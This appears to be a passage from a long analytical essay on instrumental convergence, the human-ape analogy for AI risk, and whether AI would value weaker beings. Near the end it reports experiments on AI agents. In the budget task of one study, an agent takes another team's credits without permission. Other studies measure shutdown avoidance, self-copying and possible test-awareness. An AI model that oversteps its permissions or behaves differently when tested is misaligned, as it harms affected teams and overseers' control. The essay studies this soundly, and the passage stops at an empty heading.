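Even a perfectly coherent agent would not necessarily seek resources. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes a point by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behavior is consistent with coherence, because a utility function can assign 1 to doing exactly what the agent does and 0 to doing anything else. By this standard, a robot that twitches at random is a perfect maximizer, even though it has no use for resources such as a forest.

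Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about what coherence arguments imply. Goal-directed behavior here means consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. An agent that already has some goals but sometimes works against itself in pursuing them will get more of what it wants as it removes the conflicts. So pressure toward coherence could make such an agent more goal-directed, even though coherence doesn't require it to have goals.

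Grace's point depends on where the agent starts, and companies are unlikely to sell a robot that twitches at random. They want systems that get results, and training on long tasks rewards results, so it is reasonable to expect advanced AI to care about outcomes. But that expectation comes from how companies train AI, and it leaves open which outcomes the AI will care about. These could include the survival of chimpanzees.

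### Agents with many values

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen rejects the ideal of a single utility function in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that any realistic decision involves many values that interact, so nobody can score them separately and add up the results. Someone buying a chair may care about its price, safety, beauty and effect on the environment, and how much each matters may depend on the others. Following the earlier cyberneticist Ross Ashby, Heylighen describes achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits.

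He adds that no physical computer could work out a complete utility function for the real world, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. A world described by just 300 yes-or-no facts would have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. On his account, values make intelligence possible under these conditions by directing attention to what is relevant. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, which absorb human values from human writing, and that the scenario of converging instrumental values can't happen.

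If he is right, having many competing values is normal for an intelligent agent, and humans are a better test of the thesis than the imaginary maximizer. But his conclusion about convergence doesn't follow. A chess program can't calculate the consequences of every move either, yet it tries to keep its pieces, because pieces are useful in most positions. Uncertainty about the future is a good reason to collect things that are useful in many possible futures. Heylighen's own examples of agents with complex values are animals, which he describes as seeking resources in order to survive, grow and reproduce. (He thinks language models have no such drive, but that is a separate argument.)

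Having many values may affect how much an agent takes. A thirsty animal wants just enough water to quench its thirst. An agent that only keeps variables within limits could also stop once it had enough, provided that all its wants are limited. Having many values also makes it more likely that one of them favors a particular species, but values unrelated to that species won't protect it, however many there are.

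### What the reply costs its defenders

Defenders of instrumental convergence who dismiss human restraint because humans are incoherent must also dismiss human ambition as evidence. They could no longer cite empires, monopolies, the way humans have taken over other animals' land, or Yudkowsky's example of humanity spreading over the Earth. They would be left with theorems, such as those of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and the behavior of AI systems.

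Human mistakes can lead people to take too much as well as too little. People buy things they never use, and whalers who raced each other took more whales than would have been best for the industry. This undermines one way defenders of instrumental convergence might dismiss human restraint while still counting human greed as evidence. They could say that confusion can hide a tendency to gather resources but can't create one.

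Defenders of the tendency version can answer more simply that people protect some species because they value them. The thesis has always allowed for such agents, and this answer lets its defenders keep citing human ambition. But they can't then treat the protection of chimpanzees as a lapse that a more rational agent would correct, because a perfectly coherent agent that valued chimpanzees would protect them too, and would probably do it better.

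## How much weight the record of one species can bear

Writers who warn about AI often cite what humans have done to the other apes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes in *Human Compatible*, as quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." He doesn't want humans to end up in the same position with machines.

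In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) makes what he calls the second species argument. He sees a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, people will build autonomous AIs that are much more intelligent than humans and pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, and that these AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Humans would then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo accepts that evolution and AI development aren't fully analogous, but he thinks humans are the best example we have of a generally intelligent agent.

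In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but gives several reasons for caution. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans have only limited control over other species, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for it. Most importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI. In a later essay, Carlsmith reduces the argument to the advice that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans," and calls it "very far from airtight logic."

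AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists three counterarguments. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them, calculators are better than people at sums but don't dominate anyone, and human power may come from shared culture more than from individual brains. The list doesn't include the fact that humans protect some of the species they dominate.

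### Counting both halves of the record

If the harm humans have done to gorillas is evidence about how powerful agents behave, so is the protection humans have given them. Citing the lost forests while dismissing the reserves as a human quirk is selective. So is citing the reserves while leaving out the lost forests, as Musk did when he used chimpanzees to argue that a curious AI would spare people.

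Russell could reply that his argument is mainly about control. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) mentions both the species that "survive only because we deign to allow it" and those that humans have already wiped out. A gorilla in a well-guarded reserve depends on human decisions as much as a gorilla in a shrinking forest does. So conservation is no evidence against the claim that a more capable species gains control over less capable ones.

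The human record is evidence about how a more capable species treats less capable ones, and it is mixed. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) describes a range from care to exploitation. People treat pets almost as persons and livestock as tools of industry, and they write ethical rules to protect laboratory animals while justifying the animals' suffering as necessary for progress. Anyone who uses this record to predict that an AI would wipe humans out has to explain why it would treat humans as they treated the dodo rather than as they treat dogs.

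### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the two halves of the record might combine. They illustrate the reasoning and don't estimate anything.

Suppose that exactly one of three hypotheses is true: the universal version of instrumental convergence, the tendency version, or the hypothesis that there is no tendency, so most agents have no particular reason to seek resources. Gallow's milk-fetching agent is a counterexample to the universal version if that version covers every conceivable agent, so here it covers only agents that evolve or that people build.

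The evidence is that humans have displaced other species over much of the Earth and that they protect some species at what looks like a net loss. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance it gives to each piece of evidence, then divide by the total so the results add up to 100 percent.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of widespread displacement | Chance of costly protection | Product | Result |
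|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal version | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.0057 | 2% |
| Tendency version | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2250 | 86% |
| No tendency | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0300 | 12% |

Strictly speaking, the universal version rules out protecting another species at a net loss to the protector. The 0.02 is the chance that we have misjudged the case and there was no net loss.

Leaving out half of the evidence changes the result a lot. Counting only the displacement would put the probability of the universal version at about 36 percent, while counting only the protection would put it at 2 percent and raise the probability of "no tendency" from 20 to 28 percent.

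Protection is evidence almost entirely against the universal version. The tendency version starts out 2.5 times as probable as no tendency, and displacement makes it 7.5 times as probable. Protection doesn't change that ratio, because it has a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses. A critic might say that agents with no pull toward resources would be more likely to protect other species, and raise the probability of protection under "no tendency" to 0.8. Even then, the probability of "no tendency" is only 17 percent.

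The strong version isn't in the table because it is a forecast about AI. Human treatment of apes is evidence about that forecast only if AI systems resemble humans in the relevant ways. They may not, in part because humans steer AI development, as Carlsmith points out.

### When self-interest could explain the protection

If self-interest could easily explain the protection, so that a resource maximizer had a 0.4 chance of producing it, the universal version would have a probability of about 31 percent, the tendency version 61 percent and no tendency 8 percent. The universal version would end up roughly where it started, because the evidence from protection only slightly outweighs the evidence from displacement.

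So the result depends on why people protect species. The rescue of the California condor supports a figure near 0.02, since it is very hard to see how saving the birds repaid the cost. A reserve on steep land that nobody wanted to farm supports 0.4 or more. One case like the condor is stronger evidence against the universal version than a dozen such reserves combined.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a high figure more plausible for some relationships. It models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that is stronger than humans and chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, stealing everything drives them away and reduces the AI's future income. If they can't leave, the AI takes some but not all of what they make. They can still threaten to produce only enough to live on, which leads a patient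 AI to pay in advance for goods it could have stolen.

This is a good reason to expect a selfish agent to leave something to a weaker one that works for it. It doesn't explain chimpanzee reserves, because chimpanzees produce little that humans want to take and can't threaten to stop producing it.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The table treats displacement and protection as independent under each hypothesis. But people pay to save rare animals largely because other people have made them rare. If there were no general tendency to seek resources, widespread displacement would also suggest that humans are an unusually greedy species, which would be less likely to protect anything at a loss. Lowering the chance of protection under "no tendency" from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the probability of that hypothesis from 12 percent to about 5.

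People also chose the example after seeing the record. Humans have dealt with a great many species, which gives someone looking for a case of restraint many chances to find one. Suppose that under the universal version, each case has a 0.02 chance of looking like costly protection when it isn't. If a critic can search 25 unrelated cases, the chance that at least one looks that way is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 0.4. Under the other two hypotheses, the search is almost certain to succeed. The probability of the universal version is then about 18 percent instead of 2.

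The same warning applies to the gorilla, which illustrates human dominance much better than the house mouse does. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* similarly criticizes Bostrom's parable of sparrows who try to raise an owl as their servant. The parable may fit humans and AI, but so may mutualism, in which each species provides something the other needs. Which analogy to use depends on how likely each relationship is, and an example chosen to fit one of them doesn't show that.

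Better numbers and a fixed list of cases could correct these two mistakes. The third is harder to correct because all the evidence comes from one lineage.

### Why many countries don't make many cases

Nearly every country has protected land, but these countries are not independent cases. In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in 350 societies and inferred how societies develop. Francis Galton objected that societies might share a custom because they had borrowed it or inherited it from common ancestors. Governments also borrow conservation laws from one another, and all the people who write those laws belong to one species.

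Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent cases a group of n related ones is worth:

n / (1 + d(n − 1))

Here d is the share of the variation in how intelligent beings treat weaker ones that lies between species rather than within them. The higher it is, the more alike members of the same species are. If d is 0.5, then 190 human countries count as about two independent cases. If d is 0.1, they count as between nine and ten. Adding more countries never takes the total above 1/d. Nobody can estimate d, because that would require at least two intelligent species.

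Biologists have met this problem when trying to explain why traits occur together. In *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) simulated two groups of related species with two traits that evolved independently. On the branch leading to one group, they added a single abrupt change in both traits, with the change in one unrelated to the change in the other. The larger the change, the more often a standard method that allows for ancestry reported a significant link between the traits. In *Characterizing and mitigating confounding by unreplicated evolutionary events in phylogenetic regression*, Wang, Edge and colleagues (2025) propose a correction that works in some circumstances. But it relies on comparing many branches of a family tree, and only one branch has produced a species that runs wildlife reserves.

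Humans are intelligent, but they are also mammals that spend years raising helpless young, and either trait might explain their fondness for other animals. An intelligent species descended from octopuses, whose mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, might have no such feeling. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the human record, however many examples of conservation it contains.

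### What a single case can still tell us

Astronomers have argued about a similar inference for years. Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet could support it, which many people took as a sign that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, pointed out that the people drawing this conclusion could exist only on a planet where life began early enough for them to evolve. They compared a high rate of life starting with a very low one. The early start favors the high rate by roughly

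Δt₂ / Δt₁

where Δt₁ is how long life took to appear and Δt₂ is the longest it could have taken if observers were to exist by now. On optimistic assumptions, life took 0.2 billion years and could have taken 3 billion, a ratio of 15. On conservative ones, the figures are 0.8 and 0.9 billion, a ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence at all. The answer therefore depended mostly on the probabilities people started with. Finding one independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence.

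A single case can still be useful evidence. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) argues that we can in principle reason from a sample of one, as long as we accept that the resulting uncertainty is wide. It also warns that a starting assumption that seems neutral can considerably affect the conclusion. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) uses formal rules to choose its starting assumptions and still finds odds of more than 3 to 1 in favor of life being common where conditions resemble those of the early Earth.

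In the table, displacement favors the tendency version over no tendency by 3 to 1, and protection doesn't change that. The human record is probably about that strong as evidence. Someone who started with 60 percent on no tendency, 30 on the tendency version and 10 on the universal version would end with about 40, 59 and 1, and might still reasonably disagree with the person who made the table.

Other lineages can help answer some questions about intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a 2012 paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom ask whether human evolution shows that engineers can build intelligence. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rare it is elsewhere. But octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligent behavior on branches that didn't lead to humans, so they provide unbiased evidence.

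There is no comparable evidence about conservation from other species, since none has had humans' power to exterminate other species. *Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues that evolution doesn't tend toward humanlike intelligence. If that is right, another species is unlikely to acquire that power.

### Whether intelligence converges on preservation

Some people draw a bolder conclusion from conservation. They argue that preserving complex things is itself a convergent means, so more capable agents will tend to preserve more.

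On this view, nearly any agent benefits from becoming more intelligent, which it does by finding patterns in the world and storing them compactly. It learns little from its own simulations because it already has the rules that generate them. Life on Earth, and human civilization in particular, is the richest known source of patterns that a superintelligence wouldn't have made itself. An AI that destroyed humanity would lose data, and one that meddled with people would contaminate it. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might leave people alone, in case something it learned from them helped it against a rival AI. Supporters cite the strength of the environmental movement, the rules that keep outsiders away from isolated peoples in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, and the sterilizing of Mars probes.

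The theory has problems even if we accept its premises. Chess programs have become far better than any human by playing only against themselves, so an agent can gain a lot from simulation. And an AI that seeks novelty may find an arrangement of matter that produces more of it than people do, as Patel suggested to Musk.

The examples also don't all support the theory. Scientists sterilize Mars probes partly so that they won't mistake bacteria from Earth for Martian life, which fits the theory well. But people keep visitors away from isolated islanders largely to protect the islanders from disease. An agent collecting data would care at least as much about obscure beetles as about bald eagles, but Americans spend more on conserving the eagles.

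The remaining evidence is the trend toward conservation. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) reports a broader trend, that humans have become nicer, less violent and more inclusive as they advanced, and replies with the orthogonality thesis. But that thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't rebut a trend offered as evidence of what is likely.

A better reply is that the trend has happened only once. Wealth, cities, schooling and the number of endangered species all grew alongside conservation, and any of them might have caused it. Scarcity alone could explain much of the trend, because people seldom campaign to save an animal that is still common. To show that intelligence was responsible, we would need to see several lineages become powerful independently and most of them start protecting other species.

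AI systems may not provide an independent second case, because developers train them largely on human writing, which includes a great deal of praise for forests and whales. If such a system favored preserving nature, it might have converged on the same value as humans, or it might have copied it.

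## Whether artificial agents would come to value weaker beings

If an AI's concern for weaker beings leads it to spare people, it makes no difference to them whether the AI copied that concern from human writing or developed it independently. The rescue of the California condor shows that at least one kind of intelligent agent will spend money to help a creature that gives it nothing useful in return. We don't know whether AI systems would have a similar motive toward people.

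Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an online exchange with Soares that artificial agents might come to value weaker beings. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, but he objects to the claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

### A millionth and a trillionth

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He is concerned with tiny shares, enough for a trivial effort but not a sacrifice. He says people kill cows when it is useful to them but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small reason. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on whatever weak agents happened to exist. As he reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares are about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Such an AI would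 be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and Christiano wants a strong reason for that confidence.

He also argues that an agent with many unrelated preferences is more likely to have a kind one. Suppose an AI has 1,000 motives of equal strength, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. That one motive would make up a thousandth of the AI's motivation, which is far more than a trillionth. The 86 percent figure assumes that the motives arise independently. If training shapes them all in the same way, the chance may be little higher than 1 in 500.

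World output in 2023 was a little over $100 trillion, so a millionth of it was a little over $100 million and a trillionth a little over $100. Governments spent more than 700 times the larger amount on biodiversity and landscapes. Even if only 1% of that went to wildlife for its own sake, humanity would pass Christiano's test.

But much of that spending isn't kindness in his sense. Conservationists protect species, and a species doesn't want anything. If they shoot goats to save a rare plant, they are spending money on something the goats would presumably object to. Animal shelters and cruelty inspectors are better examples, and they almost certainly cost more than a millionth of world output. The measure also counts only help. People spend far more on raising animals in conditions that the animals wouldn't choose, so an agent can pass the test and still treat most weaker beings badly. (Soares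 doubts that humans pass it at all, because he thinks people would rather improve weaker creatures than give them what they want.)

### Whether humans are a freak case

Christiano gives little weight to the objection that one species is too small a sample. He argues that anyone who expects kindness to be rare is relying on a guess about all possible minds, which nobody has surveyed, and he trusts one observation more than that guess.

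Suppose, for illustration, that either 90 percent of intelligent minds are at least slightly kind or only 1 percent are, and that someone gives the first possibility a 1 in 1,000 chance. Learning that humans are slightly kind should raise that to about 8 percent. Soares, who disagrees with Christiano, summarized Christiano's argument in similar terms. On that view, the next mind starts with around a 50 percent chance of being kind, and arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 percent but not to 0.1 percent. Both calculations treat AI systems as draws from the same pool as humans, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

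A related objection is that people single out kindness only because they happen to have it, just as every species might expect to find its own quirks everywhere. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake about art, because people would only ask whether an AI will like art if they liked it themselves. But he thinks any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, so human quirks didn't determine the question. This answer is good but perhaps incomplete, because a species with no kindness would also worry about being killed but might never think of kindness as something that could save it.

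Other critics argue that people evolved to care for their babies and relatives, and that kindness toward others, such as chimpanzees, is a by-product. Christiano replies that developers select AI systems for doing what people like and for appearing kind, which could have by-products too. Humans can also tell relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, yet they still care a little about weak strangers, so simple confusion doesn't explain that care.

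Yudkowsky's more detailed version lists about ten conditions that helped make humans kind. As Christiano summarizes them, early humans needed to trade favors but weren't clever enough to track them exactly. Their neighbors were usually their allies. They understood other people by imagining themselves in those people's place, and they later acquired religions and a belief in objective morality. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky concludes that aliens have perhaps a 5 percent chance of being nice and AI systems roughly none.

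The chance that a species is kind depends heavily on how the conditions for kindness combine. If ten conditions each independently have an even chance of holding, and kindness requires all of them, only one species in 1,024 will be kind. If any one of them is enough to produce a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 will have some. Christiano thinks the conditions on Yudkowsky's list add up rather than depending on one another, so a species missing some of them probably has others that produce a similar effect. This fits Yudkowsky's list, because trading favors and imagining other people's feelings each seem able to produce some concern without the other. The conditions would not add up this way if kindness toward powerless creatures needed a rare combination, and we can't tell from humans alone whether it does.

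Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks a mind that becomes much more intelligent will rethink concepts such as "preference" and "existing beings," and that its kindness may not survive this in any form that helps living people. He compared this to people who stopped believing in sky gods and also stopped making sacrifices to them, without feeling that they had given up any of their values. Christiano doubts that humans would abandon nearly all their kindness to existing creatures if they had more time to think. Another participant pointed out that an agent with some kindness could foresee such a change and avoid it.

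The objection Christiano finds most compelling is that evolution shaped human kindness before people were very intelligent. If evolution had kept working on people after that, it might have replaced kindness with calculation about whom they would benefit from helping. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. Christiano answers that this would remove kindness only if being kind put the AI at a disadvantage in training. But he agrees that an AI will stop being kind if its developers train it for long enough on tasks in which kindness is a serious handicap.

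Training could plausibly penalize concern for weaker beings. If a company trained an AI to run a business and rewarded it only for profit, concern for suppliers or cleaners might lower its score. Such concern would make no difference to an AI's score on algebra proofs.

During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat toward thinking that an AI with haphazard motives would keep people alive but change them to suit itself.

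### Two ways of acquiring values

Christiano's argument is stronger if training resembles evolution in the ways that matter for kindness. Heylighen traces human values back to the needs of the first living cells. A bitter taste partly replaces natural selection by making an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. He argues that natural selection promotes selfishness because organisms compete for food and territory.

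Language models get their preferences from training. Developers first train them to predict the next words in billions of human texts, then adjust them according to people's ratings of their answers. They have never had to find food or drive off a rival. Heylighen therefore thinks they have "acquired preferences" but no desire to dominate anyone, and he worries more about how readily they flatter their users.

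| | Human evolution | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|
| What succeeds | Surviving and raising offspring | Predicting human writing, then pleasing raters and solving tasks |
| Possible sources of kindness | Care for the young, exchange of favors, empathy | Human writing, approval from raters |
| What unkindness can gain | Food, territory, mates | Usually nothing, but sometimes a quicker way to finish a task |
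| After intelligence appears | Slow further change | Intensive further training |

The first three rows support Christiano's view. If kindness arose in a species that often stood to gain from cruelty, it seems odd to rule it out in systems that have imitated kind people and seldom gain from being cruel. Most of the support for Yudkowsky and Soares comes from the last row.

Yudkowsky also thinks that rewarding an AI won't give it the values its developers intend. Evolution favored people who ate energy-rich food and had children, and their descendants invented ice cream and condoms. An AI rewarded for kindness might come to want something that went along with kindness in training, such as people saying thank you, and then prefer a machine that said thank you all day. Christiano finds this inconsistent, because Yudkowsky also explains how human niceness survived in conditions evolution never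 prepared people for, and the pressures that produced it were apparently weaker than those on AI.

Heylighen's account is a weaker argument against instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot had no survival instinct either, yet it had a reason to avoid being switched off. Heylighen accepts that a language model can set itself goals that serve a user's request, and staying switched on could be one of them.

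### Learning from people and learning from results

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the human brain, rejects the comparison between artificial superintelligence (ASI) and today's language models. He agrees that current models are not ruthless, but he thinks this is because they learned nearly all their abilities by imitating people, and that imitation won't produce superintelligence.

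His argument starts from the fact that an AI choosing its actions at random would never found a successful company or invent a new science. He sees only two ways an AI could find the rare actions that work. It could copy what skilled people do, or it could have desires about the future and search for whatever actions would fulfill them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.

Byrnes says algorithms of the second kind are ruthless unless programmers go out of their way to prevent it. They turn a modest aim into an extreme one. If the aim is to make a person happy, the surest method may be to drug her. A rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught lying. He says evolution gave humans social instincts that hold this tendency in check, and that nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

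Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years to show why imitation won't be enough. Humans invented language, science and industry without textbooks. To do something similar, the models would have to keep learning and have some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to judge ideas by whether they work, because otherwise errors would pile up. Over the centuries, human writing would account for less and less of what the models knew, and their niceness would fade as a result.

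Readers replied to Byrnes in several ways:

- One reader thought developers could keep training a model's character throughout this process, so that good character would never shrink to nothing. He put the chance of this working at more than 50 percent for AI at about the human level, and was less sure about superintelligence.
- The same reader doubted that there are only two ways to learn. People constantly change their minds because something surprised them, which is neither copying someone else nor pursuing a goal.
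- Another pointed out that people themselves learn from results without being ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people might do the same.

Byrnes answered the last point by distinguishing what a person knows from how she learns. He said that a model that read the diaries of 1,000 people studying a branch of mathematics would learn the subject and even its common misunderstandings, but not how to invent a new branch. He also repeated that continual learning needs some standard of success, and that a model that learned from that standard for long enough would end up maximizing it ruthlessly.

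Humans are a difficult case for his argument because, by his own account, they invented everything they have through consequentialism, yet some of them spend their careers breeding endangered condors. So learning from results doesn't always make an agent ruthless, and his forecast depends on developers failing to find a substitute for social instincts. Evolution produced those instincts without anyone designing them, which is roughly Christiano's point. But evolution also produced many animals that show no concern for other species, and developers may get only a few tries.

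### What language models do about animals

A superintelligence might be to people roughly what people are to chimpanzees, so researchers can learn something from how AI systems treat animals. Most of the work so far has tested what language models write about animals.

The first version of AnimalHarmBench, released in 2025, tested models with thousands of questions, some inviting harm to an animal and some inviting concern for it. Three other language models judged whether each answer made harm more or less likely. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, the 22 evaluation runs showed models mimicking human biases between species, including a preference for popular animals such as elephants and dolphins. US spending on endangered species shows a similar pattern, which suggests that the models copied their preferences from people, including the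 neglect of beetles as well as the affection for eagles.

A second version, Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* (later renamed ANIMA), focuses on moral reasoning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes it as a test of 26 questions on subjects such as farming, city planning and encounters with fictional species. Models that refuse to discuss animals score poorly. But the scores are hard to interpret. In *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (ANIMA)*, a critic examined whether a higher score goes with a lower risk to animals, and whether equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in risk.

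In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), researchers gave models a questionnaire that measures prejudice in favor of one's own species, and all but one scored well below the human average. But when the models had to choose between saving humans and saving animals, they favored humans more strongly than adults did, and far more strongly than children did. The researchers note that this preference isn't necessarily prejudice, since someone might save humans because of their greater mental abilities.

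A less comforting result from the same study is that nearly all the models consistently favored the more mentally capable being, whether it was a human or a chimpanzee. A doctor who can save only one of two patients could reasonably choose this way, but a superintelligence that applied the same rule to itself and people would put itself first.

A model's statements may also be a poor guide to its actions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) notes that the earlier tests measure only text and don't show whether concern for animals affects what a model does when it has tools. Its own test has the model act as a travel agent, and the title suggests that the model will book a bullfight. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, a post by the researchers about the work, adds that a model may condemn cruelty in conversation and then ignore it during an unrelated task.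 Many people who love animals are similarly inconsistent on vacation.

*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model's concern for animals withstands pressure. The researchers hide an animal welfare issue in an ordinary request and see whether the model raises it unprompted. They then make three rounds of scripted objections to see whether the model changes its position. Christiano's exchange with Soares was about values that survive enormous changes in an AI's intelligence, so a value that gave way after three objections would count for little in that debate.

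*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closest of these tests to measuring costly protection, because it measures whether AI agents will pay to avoid killing animals. Its results should be read with some care, because money in a game may matter to an agent only as a score, and a model may pay because it has learned that people approve of such choices. Survey researchers face the same problem when people say they would pay $80 to protect birds.

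### Whether models take the useful shortcut

Other researchers have tested whether AI systems pursue the means that instrumental convergence predicts. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers reward a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math and coding problems. This method is closer than imitation to the learning from results that Byrnes describes.

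Researchers gave a model the same 76 tasks at 16 points in its training. In one task, the model manages a project that has fallen behind and must write a progress report for a boss who may replace it. A second model checked each response for behavior such as deception, avoiding shutdown or self-copying.

| Stage of training | Share of responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
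| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Of the 19 tasks that drew an instrumental response at the start, 13 no longer did at the end, while three other tasks had begun to. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental responses fell from 35.5 percent before reinforcement learning to 22.4 percent after it.

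Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics gives it little incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. If so, the result fits Christiano's view that training strengthens or removes a tendency depending on what the tasks reward. The result is weaker evidence about training on long projects where money and time would help.

The percentages are uncertain. When a third model judged the same responses, it agreed with the first judge only 69 percent of the time on average, and 55 percent at the peak. The test also measures only what the model writes, and later training might have made the model less likely to express such reasoning without changing the underlying tendency.

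Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested actions instead. They gave ten models seven office tasks on a simulated computer system, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could take credits from another team without permission. The researchers ran each model on each task three times under each of eight conditions. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent.

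| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Same, but someone is monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical and the agent's existence is at issue | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

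The agents took a permitted shortcut far more often when it was useful, as an agent would if it were choosing means to an end. Telling them that the task was critical had no effect. Blocking the approved route had the largest effect, and most agents that took a shortcut had tried the approved route first. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, a reminder of the rules cut the number of shortcuts on blocked tasks from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

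When the approved route was blocked, agents still avoided the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, which generally meant failing the task. In the budget task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. Stopping is a form of restraint that sacrifices the agent's own goal, but it shows respect for a rule more than concern for the team whose credits were at risk. An agent that spares people only because of a rule would be safe only as long as it followed the rule.

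The two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the shortcuts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the tasks were short and had no real victims, and that they recorded behavior rather than motives. They also can't rule out that some models recognized they were being tested without saying so. Outside these experiments, developers have reported AI agents exceeding the limits set for them while carrying out assigned work.

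### Evidence from agents without power

These tests are small and rough, but they should count for more than the analogy with humans and chimpanzees in predicting how AI systems will behave. The analogy requires us to assume that a very different process will produce similar values. With the tests, researchers can observe the systems directly and change one condition at a time. They have also found differences that the analogy couldn't have predicted, such as the gap between models from different companies. If one model takes the shortcut in 17 percent of runs, including those where it was permitted, and another never takes it, an AI's behavior probably depends a good deal on who trained it and how.

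One advantage of the human record over evidence from AI systems is that humans have long had chimpanzees at their mercy, while no AI system has ever had people at its mercy. Today's models depend on human approval, so a model that cares about people and one that has only learned to please them have reason to behave the same way. Current models also own nothing, so nobody can measure what share of their resources they would give up for someone weaker.

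Far more capable systems may differ from today's in the respects that Byrnes and Christiano argue about. Developers may train them for much longer on results, with a much smaller share of human writing in the training data. The systems may also be better at recognizing tests, which would make a perfect score less reassuring than it is now.

Researchers could still test part of that disagreement on existing models. They could give each model the animal tests and the shortcut tests at many points in its training, as Alparslan and colleagues did with theirs, and extend the training to long projects in which kindness lowers the model's score. If the model's concern for animals faded as training on results continued, that would be evidence of the process Byrnes and Yudkowsky fear. If the concern lasted despite the lower score, Christiano's trillionth would look easy to reach.

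## What preserving humans would cost an AI, and what preservation would mean

An AI willing to use a trillionth of its resources on people will save them only if doing so takes no more than that. Many who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone think sparing it would take a trivial share of the AI's resources, because Earth is such a small part of the solar system. The usual test case is an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the planet.

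### The price of sunlight

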